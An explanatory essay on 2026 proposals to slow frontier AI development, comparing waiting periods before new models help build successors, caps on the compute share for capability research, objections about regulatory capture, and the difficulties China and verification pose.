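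Amodei published a more detailed plan on the same day. He still considered a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to VandeHei and Allen, one speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

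Anthropic began to restrain itself in smaller ways. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January and would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. The delay was about six weeks, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, had described a much longer wait. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

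A waiting period is a kind of growth limit, though it isn't described that way in any of these proposals, because it restricts how often AI can contribute to its own improvement. Even if AI became so good at research that each new model took no time to build, the waiting period would still limit the number of generations per year.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most generations possible in a year |
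|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 |
| 60 days (lower end of Amodei's proposal) | 6 |
| 90 days (upper end of Amodei's proposal) | 4 |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 1.3 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly matter today, because a new generation of models takes months to develop. A 90-day wait would begin to matter if AI cut that time to a few weeks, which is when a fast takeoff would be most dangerous. The rule is simple, needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, and takes effect only when development is very fast. But it does not limit the size of each step, and researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

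### A cap on the share of compute for capability research

Dean and Larsen proposed another approach in November 2026. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, with outside verification, and could use no more than 15% of it for capability research. Dean and Larsen estimated that this would delay progress by about a year. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) had covered a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by the AI Futures Project, where Larsen works.

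Unlike a limit on growth, a cap on the share of compute spent on capability research causes a one-time delay but doesn't lower the later growth rate. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, spends 45 on capability research and triples its compute every year. A 15% cap immediately cuts its research compute to 15 units. A year later, the company has 300 units and may again spend 45 on research. It stays one year behind because its research compute continues to triple every year.

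Under a growth limit, the delay starts at zero and keeps getting longer. If the same company kept its 45 units but could only double them each year, its research compute would be about 1.1 years behind the unrestricted path after three years and 2.2 years behind after six. The share cap is therefore better for gaining time quickly, while the growth limit is better for slowing a long takeoff. The 45% share is an assumption. A company that now uses 30% of its compute for research would have to halve that amount under the share cap and would fall behind by less than eight months.

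The share cap deals well with the movement of compute that OpenAI measured in August. Researchers can respond to a rule that restricts only the strongest model by moving to the next strongest, but if a cap covers all capability research, the compute has to go to customers, safety work or some other use outside the cap. The company also loses less money than it would by leaving chips idle, so it has less reason to resist.

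But the cap lets companies with more customers do more research. A developer could raise its allowance by buying chips to serve the public, while a small research company with few customers would have to cut back the most. The compute used to serve customers could also be moved back to research if the cap ended. The company in the example could return to 45% within days, tripling its research compute.

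Auditors would have to decide what counts as capability research, and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's progress on alignment had been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training, began as alignment research and became the basis of commercial chatbots. A company could exploit this overlap by describing capability work as safety work, or it could do capability work where auditors do not look. Random checks, access to staff and protection for whistleblowers would make this riskier, but auditors would still face difficult judgments about honest companies.

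### Regulatory capture, China and verification

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". In his view, risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and the makers of small specialized models cannot. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

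Sacks's objection is reasonable for audits that apply to everyone. It is weaker against a growth limit or a waiting period for frontier models, which would restrict the leaders most and leave small developers free to catch up. Lehane wanted OpenAI's preferred rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. That would address Sacks's objection, but the rules would not cover the downloadable models.

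Other critics thought the leaders would use coordination to protect themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was causing a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

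A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, but the leaders' interests make it important that somebody else sets the terms. By the end of November, Amodei was saying that only a legal requirement could ensure that every company complied, which partly answers Karpf. A law would also largely remove the need for an antitrust exemption.

China makes every version of a coordinated slowdown harder. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, so he wanted the US to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments had agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which is a start but does not limit development. Without China's participation, American companies could slow down only for as long as their lead lasted. Export controls may lengthen that lead, but they also give China a reason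 to see a slowdown as another way to keep it behind.

Any agreement with China would depend on verification, and for that purpose OpenAI's 2023 choice to target compute still looks sensible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that compute can be measured and restricted. The 2026 proposals mostly require inspectors to know much more than how many chips a developer has: whether a model has adequate safeguards, whether it is already helping to build its successor, or what share of the chips is used for capability research.

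Rivals could supply that information only by giving inspectors much deeper access, and governments would have to trust the results. VandeHei and Allen reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.
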